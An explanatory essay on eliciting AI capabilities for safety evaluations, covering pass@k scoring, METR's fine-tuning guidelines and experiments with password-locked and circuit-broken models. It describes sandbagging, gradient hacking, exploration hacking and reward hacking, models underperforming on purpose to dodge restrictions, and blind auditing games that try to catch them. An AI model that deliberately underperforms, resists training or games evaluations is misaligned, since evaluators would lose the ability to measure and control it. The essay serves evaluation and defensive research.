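Evaluators often have a partial judge, which is better than none but not perfect. APPS, another programming benchmark, includes three sample inputs and outputs with each problem. The team had Codex write 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that passed the three samples. Submitting one of these solved 22.8% of introductory problems, compared with 4.1% for a single unfiltered attempt. A perfect judge of all 1,000 programs would have reached 25.0%. The paper calls the 22.8% "filtered pass@1", which is accurate in that only one program per problem is scored on the full tests, although Codex wrote 1,000.

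### Three separate choices

Each result below involves a choice about worked examples, a choice about attempts and a choice about training.

| Model and test | Worked examples in prompt | Attempts | Fine-tuned on similar tasks? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, HumanEval | 0 | 1 | No | 28.8% |
| Codex, HumanEval | 0 | 100, any correct | No | 70.2% |
| Codex-S, HumanEval | 0 | 1 | Yes | 37.7% |
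| Codex-S, HumanEval | 0 | 100, any correct | Yes | 77.5% |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 8 | 1 | No | 56.5% |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 8 | 40, majority vote | No | 74.4% |
| GPT-3, GSM8K | 0 | 1 | Yes | 35% |
| GPT-3, GSM8K | 0 | 100, chosen by verifier | Yes | 55% |

A full report has to state the number of examples, the number of attempts, whether the model was fine-tuned, and how the evaluator picked the answer. A label such as "zero-shot" or "pass@1" gives only one of these. The GSM8K rows can't show whether examples and a vote work better than fine-tuning and a verifier, because PaLM is three times as large as GPT-3 and the table has no score for a fine-tuned PaLM.

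The best amount of fine-tuning can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the GSM8K training problems for 100 passes. Its score with one attempt improved more or less throughout. Its score with 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because the model grew overconfident and its attempts became too alike. They therefore stopped after two passes when they wanted varied solutions for the verifier. Evaluators should settle how many attempts the model will get before deciding when to stop training, because training for too long could lower the score they want to maximize.

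Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, needs to be chosen to suit the number of attempts. For a mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, since variety helps more when only one of many attempts has to succeed.

### When many attempts are realistic

Someone who asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together needs one right answer, but a programmer with a good set of tests can use many attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. Retrying can also be cheap. At 2024 prices, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%.

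An attacker developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, can do the same by running each version against their own copy of the software to see whether it works. Attempts can also be checked in capture-the-flag challenges, where finding the hidden flag proves success. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss on such challenges. Pass@k is a fair measure of risk when attempts can be checked in these ways. It is less realistic for an attack on a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders, or for laboratory work, where checking one answer may take weeks.

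Even on a live network, though, an attacker who doesn't care which victim they hit can try several. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one in 6 of 10. The early version's counts match the worked example above, so its estimated chance of at least one success against five such networks would be about 92%. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, which would put the five-attempt figure between about 30% and over 99%.

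Developers now report results over several attempts in some of their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model's benchmark scores, Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each program on every attempt, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. Its failures were evidently concentrated on programs that it almost never solves, and an attacker would gain fairly little by retrying those.

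The system card's scoring for ExploitBench, a test on 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, is more generous. It pools five attempts at each flaw. A model earns full credit for a flaw if any attempt runs arbitrary code. Otherwise, it earns partial credit for every intermediate step that at least one attempt reached, so it can get credit for a combination of steps that no single attempt achieved. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the result.

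Scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 long attack scenarios, depend heavily on how multiple attempts are counted. Irregular, the security company that ran the test for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios but had an average success rate of 59%. The first figure is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying could achieve, and the second to what an attacker with one attempt should expect. OpenAI still describes its capability results as a lower bound and lists fine-tuning among the things that could raise them.

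## Why would a test of maximum capability need fine-tuning?

If a model with an ordinary prompt can break into a well-defended network, nobody needs to fine-tune it to show that it is dangerous. The argument for fine-tuning is about claims that a model *cannot* do something:

1. A score from prompting alone is only a lower bound on *C*(*M*, *B*), the best score within reach of the people the evaluator is worried about.
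2. Anyone who has the weights, or can pay for a fine-tuning service, can train the model. For these people, training belongs in *B*.
3. Training sometimes raises scores a great deal, and the prompted score doesn't reveal by how much.
4. So before an evaluator claims that these people can't get the model to do a task, the evaluator must either train it and see it still fail, or have other grounds for thinking that training wouldn't help enough.

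*Exploration Hacking* (2026), a paper on models that resist training, argues that a developer can make a stronger safety case if a dangerous ability does not appear even after reinforcement learning (RL).

People who consider fine-tuning optional usually hope a safety margin will provide the other grounds in step 4. Step 2 also doesn't hold for every model, because outsiders can't train one whose weights are secure and whose developer doesn't offer fine-tuning.

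### Testing GPT-4 without fine-tuning access

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, for example by earning money, renting a server and setting up a copy of itself on it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* that systems that can gather resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles could have far-reaching effects that are hard to anticipate.

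ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication, but it had not been able to fine-tune the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that fine-tuning for the task could change the result. It wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), Barnes described how her team tried to make up for the lack of fine-tuning by listing the problems they thought it would remove and correcting them by hand. Sometimes the model proposed several actions and a person chose the most promising. Sometimes a person edited out a hallucination to see whether the model would then succeed or would run into a deeper problem with its reasoning. The model also had no good way to use the web, so a person acted as its browser, carrying out commands such as "click on this". Barnes didn't think this distorted the conclusions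 much, because other people were already building browsing tools.

These corrections rest on a guess about what training would fix. The team could give the model credit for human work by correcting too much, or miss what a fine-tuned GPT-4 could do by correcting too little. Barnes called some of the corrections hacks and hoped to replace them with fine-tuning. An early version of METR's website said that the best public models seemed unable to take even fairly basic steps toward replication, but warned that the team had not yet fine-tuned them to address their weaknesses.

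Outside evaluators still don't routinely get to fine-tune the models they test. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to running it in OpenAI's Codex software. It does not list fine-tuning access.

### METR's guidelines

In 2024 METR published guidelines that turned this improvisation into a procedure. It aims to estimate what a model could do with a plausible amount of post-training enhancement, meaning any improvement someone makes after the developer has trained the model, whether by fine-tuning, prompting or adding tools.

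METR gave three reasons for fine-tuning a model before testing it instead of testing it as it is. First, someone might modify the model if the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee misuses them. Second, even if nobody outside the developer can fine-tune it, a widely released model will have many users trying clever prompts and tools, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what they will get it to do. Third, outside evaluators may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while leaving its abilities mostly intact, which is harder to do if the evaluators work to improve the model themselves.

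Evaluators first give the model good tools and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. They then run it on a development suite, review its failures, fix the most important causes and run it again. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure, or after fixing the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing. METR recommends taking any fine-tuning examples from a separate set of training tasks, so that evaluators can still use the development suite to check whether an improvement carries over to new tasks.

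Only then do the evaluators run the test suite. They sort the remaining failures into three kinds and treat each differently:

| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
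| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget | Patch it as if it were spurious, or try to fix it on the development suite and leave what remains |

Classifying a failure as spurious rather than real can change a model's score without any further training. An ordinary benchmark counts a refusal against the model, but METR lets the evaluator count it as a success, since a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove it. To keep evaluators from classifying failures however they like, METR suggests two signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct it, and it should recur in the same direction. Always underestimating a task's difficulty is a spurious failure, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes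 underestimates it probably has a real one.

The guidelines don't strictly require fine-tuning on similar tasks. When a model has a real failure on the development suite, evaluators must make a good-faith attempt to remove it, either by training the model or by improving the software around it. An evaluator who only improved the software could follow the guidelines and still not know how much the model would gain from fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples.

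METR was frank about how little evidence it had. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural groups that respond to fixes as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In METR's *Resources*, a guide to the same material, the group warned that misclassified failures could push the estimate either way. The riskier mistake for safety is to call a failure real when more training would have removed it. (METR also has rules for excluding tasks whose solutions a model has memorized, which would make the score too high.)

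### What people could make a model do, and what it might do by itself

Evaluators worry that people will train or prompt a model to do harm, and also that a model might behave differently in deployment than it did in testing, without anyone tampering with it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation for these two risks. "Human-bounding" elicitation is meant to establish the most that human adversaries could get out of a model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation is meant to establish how dangerous the model could become if something it encounters in deployment triggers behavior that it didn't show in tests.

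The main example in the second case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, perhaps because doing well would lead to restrictions. Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) explains why fine-tuning should help. In a test with no training, nothing penalizes a wrong answer, so a model that can tell it is being tested can answer wrongly on purpose, and the evaluator has to assume that it isn't doing so. In fine-tuning, a model that fails on purpose does worse on the training examples, and each update shifts its weights toward answering correctly.

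How much an evaluator still has to assume depends on the type of training. Suppose an evaluator writes multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, splits them at random into a training set and a test set, and fine-tunes the model on correct answers to the training set. The model doesn't choose the examples it learns from. According to Hubinger, the result is trustworthy unless the model can do "gradient hacking", which means thinking in ways that influence how training changes its own weights. For instance, a model might commit to failing badly if it notices that its goals have changed, so that any update that changed them would look like a mistake. Hubinger expected gradient hacking to remain very difficult until models are well beyond human ability, unless they can edit their own weights or keep records of such commitments.

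RL requires a stronger assumption than training on demonstrations, because the model has to seriously attempt the task. Hubinger gives the example of testing whether a model can rent computers from Amazon and use them to train other models. An evaluator may be able to score attempts at this without being able to demonstrate it, so RL is the natural choice. But a model can deliberately avoid making a serious attempt, which is called exploration hacking, and then RL has nothing to reinforce. Training on some human demonstrations first would help, but then the evaluator needs demonstrations again. Hubinger suggests starting with weak demonstrations and using RL to improve on them. This works best if the model can't tell which tasks people are able to demonstrate.

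Redwood Research's essay expresses less confidence in supervised fine-tuning than Hubinger does, mostly for more mundane reasons than gradient hacking. Suppose a developer has only ten dangerous tasks, and uses five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is to cooperate secretly with another AI system. A model could try hard on all the training tasks and sandbag only on that test task, so training would never correct the sandbagging. A random split protects against this when there are thousands of similar questions, but not when there are ten quite different tasks.

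Fine-tuning gives firmer support to claims about what people could do with a model than to claims about what the model might do by itself. To bound what a group of attackers could do in current conditions, evaluators need to be at least as good at improving the model as the attackers are. They can judge that by comparing staff, skills, data and computing power. In the essay's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. To bound what the model might do by itself, evaluators have to show that their training removed the hidden behavior, which they often can't observe. Fine-tuning is still much better than prompting for that purpose. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, a later work from the same organization, Redwood Research, concludes that training can easily stop sandbagging in some domains but is very unlikely to in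 others. Researchers have begun to test whether training stops sandbagging using models with deliberately hidden abilities.

### Why a fine-tuned score can still be too low

A fine-tuned score is usually a better lower bound on *C* than a prompted one, but the model may still be capable of more. In supervised fine-tuning, poor demonstrations can limit a model's performance, and even good human work may be the wrong thing to copy. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to work like the experts might give up a strategy that suits it better. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and a handful may be too few to bring out an ability. People can partly make up for this by spending longer on each demonstration, such as a week on work that a model does in five minutes.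 Extra time stops helping when models can do things that no person can demonstrate.

A fine-tuned model's score also depends on its tools and how many attempts it gets. If an evaluator gives the model a clumsy browser, the score will reflect the browser as much as the model. GPT-4 did noticeably worse in two popular open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, than in METR's own very simple one (METR, 2024). Extra attempts can also raise a fine-tuned model's score a lot, as they did for Codex-S.

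Fine-tuning can also make a model worse if the model overfits to the development tasks or learns a habit that doesn't suit the test. METR therefore tells evaluators who have several versions of a model to use the one that performs best. If fine-tuning lowers a model's score, the evaluator should report the earlier score, which is the better estimate of the model's maximum capability.

The hardest problem is that an evaluator can only use methods that exist at the time, while people can apply better methods to published weights later. Redwood Research says a developer probably can't stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". If the weights are secure, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and restrict the model if the result gets worse, but it can't withdraw weights that are already public.

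For these reasons, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, rather than to certify an upper limit on its capability. It suggests that another team later try to prove them wrong. METR accepts that if that team tried 100 strategies, one might well produce a large gain within a week. The evaluators only have to rule out known methods that would predictably work.

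### Objections about users and cost

One objection to fine-tuning is that most users never train the released model, so direct evaluation is more relevant to them. This is a reasonable concern in safety testing as well as in product descriptions. If outsiders really can't train a model, a fine-tuned score may overstate what they could do with it, and a developer might restrict a useful model unnecessarily. Fine-tuning could still approximate what millions of users might achieve by discovering better prompts, but nobody knows how closely.

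The objection is weaker when the developer sells fine-tuning or plans to publish the weights. It also depends on security holding for as long as the model remains dangerous, and it doesn't account for people inside the company. Barnes argued that using a model internally, or giving it to a few early customers, could be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone.

A more practical complaint is that fine-tuning is expensive and slow, because someone has to collect examples, run the training and read the failed attempts. METR (2024) designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A few million dollars is little compared with the cost of training a leading model but a lot for an independent evaluator, and a month is a long delay for a company about to release a product.

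Attackers have limited budgets too, so evaluators can reasonably stop once their effort matches what an attacker could manage. In 2023, Barnes proposed a similar limit, under which an auditor would get the base model and a fixed budget for improving it, then judge the improved version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they justify their elicitation by comparing it with what attackers could do. It gave one company 75% for making this comparison and naming fine-tuning as a method, but called for details such as how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

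### Can a safety margin replace fine-tuning?

A safety margin has to be at least as large as the elicitation gap, but it is hard to know the size of that gap without doing the fine-tuning that the margin was meant to replace.

METR (2024) tried to estimate the gap by testing several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and research questions. The raw pretrained model, with a few examples of agent behavior in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of them. OpenAI's June 2023 version, which had been fine-tuned as an assistant, succeeded on 30% in the same simple software. The gain, 26 percentage points before rounding, was about as large as the one METR saw from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

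METR then tried to improve the June version. It changed the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At each step, GPT-4 generated eight possible actions and the reward model picked one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has fine-tuned it competently, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

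The 8-point gain is uncertain because each of the two scores has an error of about 6 points either way. If those errors are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and a safety margin should come from the upper end of that range. More importantly, METR never fine-tuned GPT-4 itself on demonstrations of similar tasks. It fine-tuned only the copy that rated actions, and OpenAI's service allowed only supervised fine-tuning, probably of a limited kind. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about the value of general fine-tuning, but almost none about how much more fine-tuning on similar tasks would have added.

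METR may also have overestimated the gains. It chose some groups of tasks because a GPT-4 agent could already solve a few of them, which exaggerates differences between agents of about that ability. It spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so that model's 5% score was probably too low and the 26-point gain too large. However, none of the tasks focused on dangerous abilities. OpenAI had presumably done less training for those, and the room for improvement might be greater.

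The estimates were meant to feed into METR's example protocol. In the protocol, METR sorted tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person, with level 0 covering 1 to 4 minutes and each later level covering tasks four times as long. Adding up a model's success rates across the levels gives a number *L*, which converts into a "horizon" in hours:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and none at the last two, which gives an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Because *L* is an exponent, an extra 10 percentage points on each of five levels would add 0.5 to *L* and double the horizon. The evaluator is supposed to adjust the measured horizon for such gains before comparing it with a danger threshold, and to allow for further fine-tuning by others if the developer plans to publish the weights.

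METR had no thresholds it felt able to defend, but it offered a very conservative one. If a model's time horizon was below one hour, releasing the model, or even building a successor with up to four times the effective computing power, seemed unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A developer with such a model had a good reason not to spend a month on fine-tuning.

Leading models no longer have that much room. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR now defines the horizon as the length of task a model completes half the time, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the old one-hour line. Still, it would be hard to argue that a model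 like this is safe because its scores are low.

Evaluators can still use a margin with a higher threshold, but they need a better estimate of the gap. In 2025, METR judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk if trends held. It relied on an aggressive extrapolation of the model's time horizon over the next six months, and on what OpenAI told it about the model's expected capabilities and how well OpenAI had elicited them.

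## Does fine-tuning bring out abilities that prompting misses?

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how large the elicitation gap is. Researchers get around this by taking a model that can do a task, training it to hide that ability by doing the task badly, and checking which elicitation methods restore the original performance.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies when fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. The paper defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it, and the capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability. The experiments therefore test whether fine-tuning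 can bring out the same abilities as the right prompt would. They give little evidence about how far fine-tuning could take a model beyond its best prompt.

### How to lock an ability behind a password

A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a particular password. Greenblatt and colleagues made theirs by supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of example. For a problem *x*, these are

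*x* → a weak model's answer

password + *x* + password → a strong model's answer

The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

For the coding task, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model that the team fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions. The weak model was the much smaller Pythia-1B, which the team trained to imitate the strong model so that it would at least attempt the problems. The locked model started from the same pretrained Deepseek model as the strong model, so the team knew it could learn to write good code.

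They locked models on four realistic tasks and a toy one. For each realistic task, they used 10% of the problems to train the weak model, 40% to lock the ability, 30% to try to recover it without the password, and 20% to measure the result. The score was the share of problems the model got right when it always picked the most probable token.

| Task | Problems | Source of good demonstrations | Demonstrations needed |
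|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4 | A handful |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | GPT-4 | A handful |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Reference explanations | A handful, but the score stayed below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Correct answers | A few hundred |

The locked model's score with the password shows how much there is to find. Later work often reports the fraction of the gap that a method recovers:

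*R* = (*S*_after − *S*_locked) / (*S*_password − *S*_locked)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 46% after fine-tuning, *R* is 90%. A value above 100% means that the model scores higher after fine-tuning than it does with the password.

### How few demonstrations are enough

On every realistic task except MMLU, fine-tuning on 4 good demonstrations worked about as well as fine-tuning on 512. A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, though the team had to train on it many times. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because its answers are single letters, which carry less information than full worked solutions and are easier to memorize.

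The code explanation results show that adding more demonstrations can't always make up for using the wrong kind. The score stayed well below the password score no matter how many reference explanations the team used. The strong model had learned this task partly by comparing its own attempts, and had become better at it than a model that only imitates the reference explanations. When the team used the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations, fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

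Recovering locked abilities doesn't seem to get harder as models grow, at least up to a moderate size. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on grade-school science questions. Fine-tuning closed 90% to 103% of the gap, and the 32-billion-parameter model recovered fully.

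### When demonstrations are poor, narrow or missing

An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability may not have good demonstrations of it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with answers from Llama-7B, a much weaker model than the locked one with its password. The locked model outperformed Llama-7B, perhaps because it couldn't copy all of Llama's mistakes, but it often stayed far below its password score. Adding more Llama-7B answers didn't help. The team pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have underestimated its abilities.

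Even fine-tuning on bad demonstrations slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. These demonstrations were the weak model's answers, which the locked model was already imitating. Some of the gain from good demonstrations may therefore come from disturbing the lock, not from their quality. The team thinks this explains only a small part of its main results, because the effect was small and was strongest after four times as much training.

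Training on demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the model's ability on the rest. On MATH, 512 solutions from a single branch of mathematics or a single difficulty level worked as well as a mixture. On MMLU, the result depended on the subject. In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, training on either raised the score on the other, even when each area had its own password.

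If an evaluator has no good demonstrations but can tell whether an answer is right, RL may work instead. In the simplest version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the team fine-tuned it on 64 of its best answers and repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and code explanations. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves a problem. A model locked to produce random text generally didn't improve at all. A little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations first often let RL reach a high score in fewer steps.

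Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested that combination in the harder case where the evaluator can't reliably tell whether an answer is right. They trained models to underperform on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore their performance using only weaker models as supervisors. With a moderately weaker supervisor, fine-tuning on its demonstrations restored nearly full performance. With a much weaker one, fine-tuning fell short, but RL afterwards made up the difference. RL alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks from a flawed grader without doing the task better. None of these methods is dependable against a model that resists training, for example by performing well only when it can tell it is being trained.

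### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on tougher locks

Greenblatt's team didn't try to make its locks resist clever prompts, so its results can't show whether fine-tuning brings out more abilities than prompting does. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared the methods directly, and used a technique called circuit breaking to build models whose hidden abilities are harder to bring out.

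An ordinary password lock trains the model only on which words to output. Circuit breaking adds training that changes the model's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer as it processes a prompt. For prompts without the password, this training pushes the activations away from the values they take when the model is working properly. A method that only gets the model to begin a correct answer may then fail, because the computation needed to finish it is disrupted.

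On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's activations and not its weights, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that evaluators should fine-tune if they can, though combining methods also seemed to help.

A later test of these models on multiple-choice questions was less favorable to fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, got these scores:

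| Model | Answer started for the model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned with LoRA | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked Mistral, base | 57.0% | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked Mistral, instruction-tuned | 50.3% | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken Mistral, base | 60.8% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken Mistral, instruction-tuned | 25.4% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

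The first column shows results when the evaluators wrote the opening words of the model's reply, committing it to give the correct answer. Both prompting methods beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models. The best method for the circuit-broken models varied from model to model.

The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, however. The demonstrations came from MMLU, whereas Hofstätter's team had locked the models on WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Niyigaba and colleagues also used only four demonstrations in their main experiments on other models. If they did the same here, poor results on a multiple-choice task are unsurprising, since Greenblatt's team needed a few hundred. Scores also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points over five LoRA runs on the password-locked base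 model.

The same paper shows how unpredictable prompting can be. Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models, with no lock in their weights, to answer MMLU questions wrongly. Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5%. Five correct examples in the prompt raised its score only to 20.0%, while LoRA fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised it to 74.5%. Qwen3-32B improved more with examples, which raised its score from 27.3% to 73.0%, than with LoRA, which raised it to 57.1%. An evaluator who used only one method would have badly underestimated one of the two models.

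Le and colleagues dispute the finding that steering fails. They found that a password lock acts like a switch with a threshold. In one small model, a combination of activations had a value of −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until they had moved the value about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose sharply. Steering that adds a fixed amount can easily stop short of the threshold. When they set the value to its unlocked level at a few well-chosen layers, they recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on their eleven models, and 94% and 99% on the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*.

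Steering can therefore match fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, but it needs information that an evaluator may not have. Le and colleagues normally got the unlocked level by running the model with its password. When they tested dangerous knowledge without using the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap. Fine-tuning doesn't require the password, though it does require correct answers.

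Neither method worked on their own circuit-broken model. Steering made it slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, because the password brought its accuracy to within 4 points of the original model's. Fine-tuning therefore missed an ability that a prompt could bring out, though only a prompt containing the secret password. In contrast, fine-tuning could unlock the original circuit-broken models, so the outcome probably depends on the details of both the lock and the training.

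### A blind test on larger models

In all of these experiments, the people trying to recover the ability knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and their collaborators split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

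Two of the five models were sandbagging, both of them versions of Llama-3.3-70B. One, Cedar, imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B on a wide range of tasks unless its prompt began with a string of otherwise unused tokens. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Indenting the list of tools in its prompt by two spaces instead of the usual four unlocked the ability. The other three models were not sandbagging, but the red team had made them look suspicious. It trained one to overuse double negatives and another to switch languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, added so that it would look like a larger model performing badly.

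The blue team first spent 160 person-hours investigating the models without being allowed to train them. They read transcripts, examined activations, put worked examples in the prompt and tried sixteen other prompts, some of them Bible verses. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar, whose scores had improved less with prompting than Yew's.

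The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train. For each test, they took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem that the model under investigation had struggled with, and fine-tuned on it repeatedly. This raised Cedar's scores above those it got with its password, and the blue team identified it correctly. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

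The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the blue team used test scores to decide when to stop training. Unlocking Oak with the password raised its score by only 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 270% of that amount, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than removing the lock.

Fine-tuning raised the scores of honest models too. The model that overused double negatives gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. An unmodified copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which the team used for comparison, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Training it on a single coding transcript raised its score on those tasks just as much, which suggests that it had learned something general, such as how to lay out an answer. Even with fine-tuning, the blue team classified only two of the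 five models correctly.

A jump in score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know the best score a model can reach doesn't need to know why the earlier score was low. The gains on tic-tac-toe would mislead even that evaluator. Most models rose to near 100%, but their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win by repeating the game in the demonstration.

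Oak also shows a limit to using demonstrations from a different task. Training on science questions raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, which is roughly what Greenblatt's results would predict. Training on reasoning tasks raised Oak's score on those tasks by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. The difference is probably that Greenblatt's models and Cedar underperformed on both the training tasks and the test tasks, while Oak was not sandbagging on the reasoning tasks, so training on them did not push it to change its behavior on the hacking challenges. Redwood Research worries about a more extreme version of this problem, in which a model sandbags on only one of ten dangerous tasks.

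General training to stop refusals was no substitute for training on the task either. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had unlocked models by training them to comply with harmful requests. When the blue team tried this, refusals fell almost to zero but most test scores got worse. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used requests much more similar to the test. For now, they recommend that developers train on the task being evaluated to remove any sandbagging.

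### Are deliberately hidden abilities too easy to recover?

Researchers usually add a password lock in a short training run, after the model has learned the task or most of what it needs for it. Earlier work found that such fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, which more fine-tuning easily undoes. If so, one demonstration may be enough to unlock a model more because the lock is weak than because the method is powerful. Taylor and colleagues raise this concern about their own results. A model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning might be harder to unlock than Cedar or Oak.

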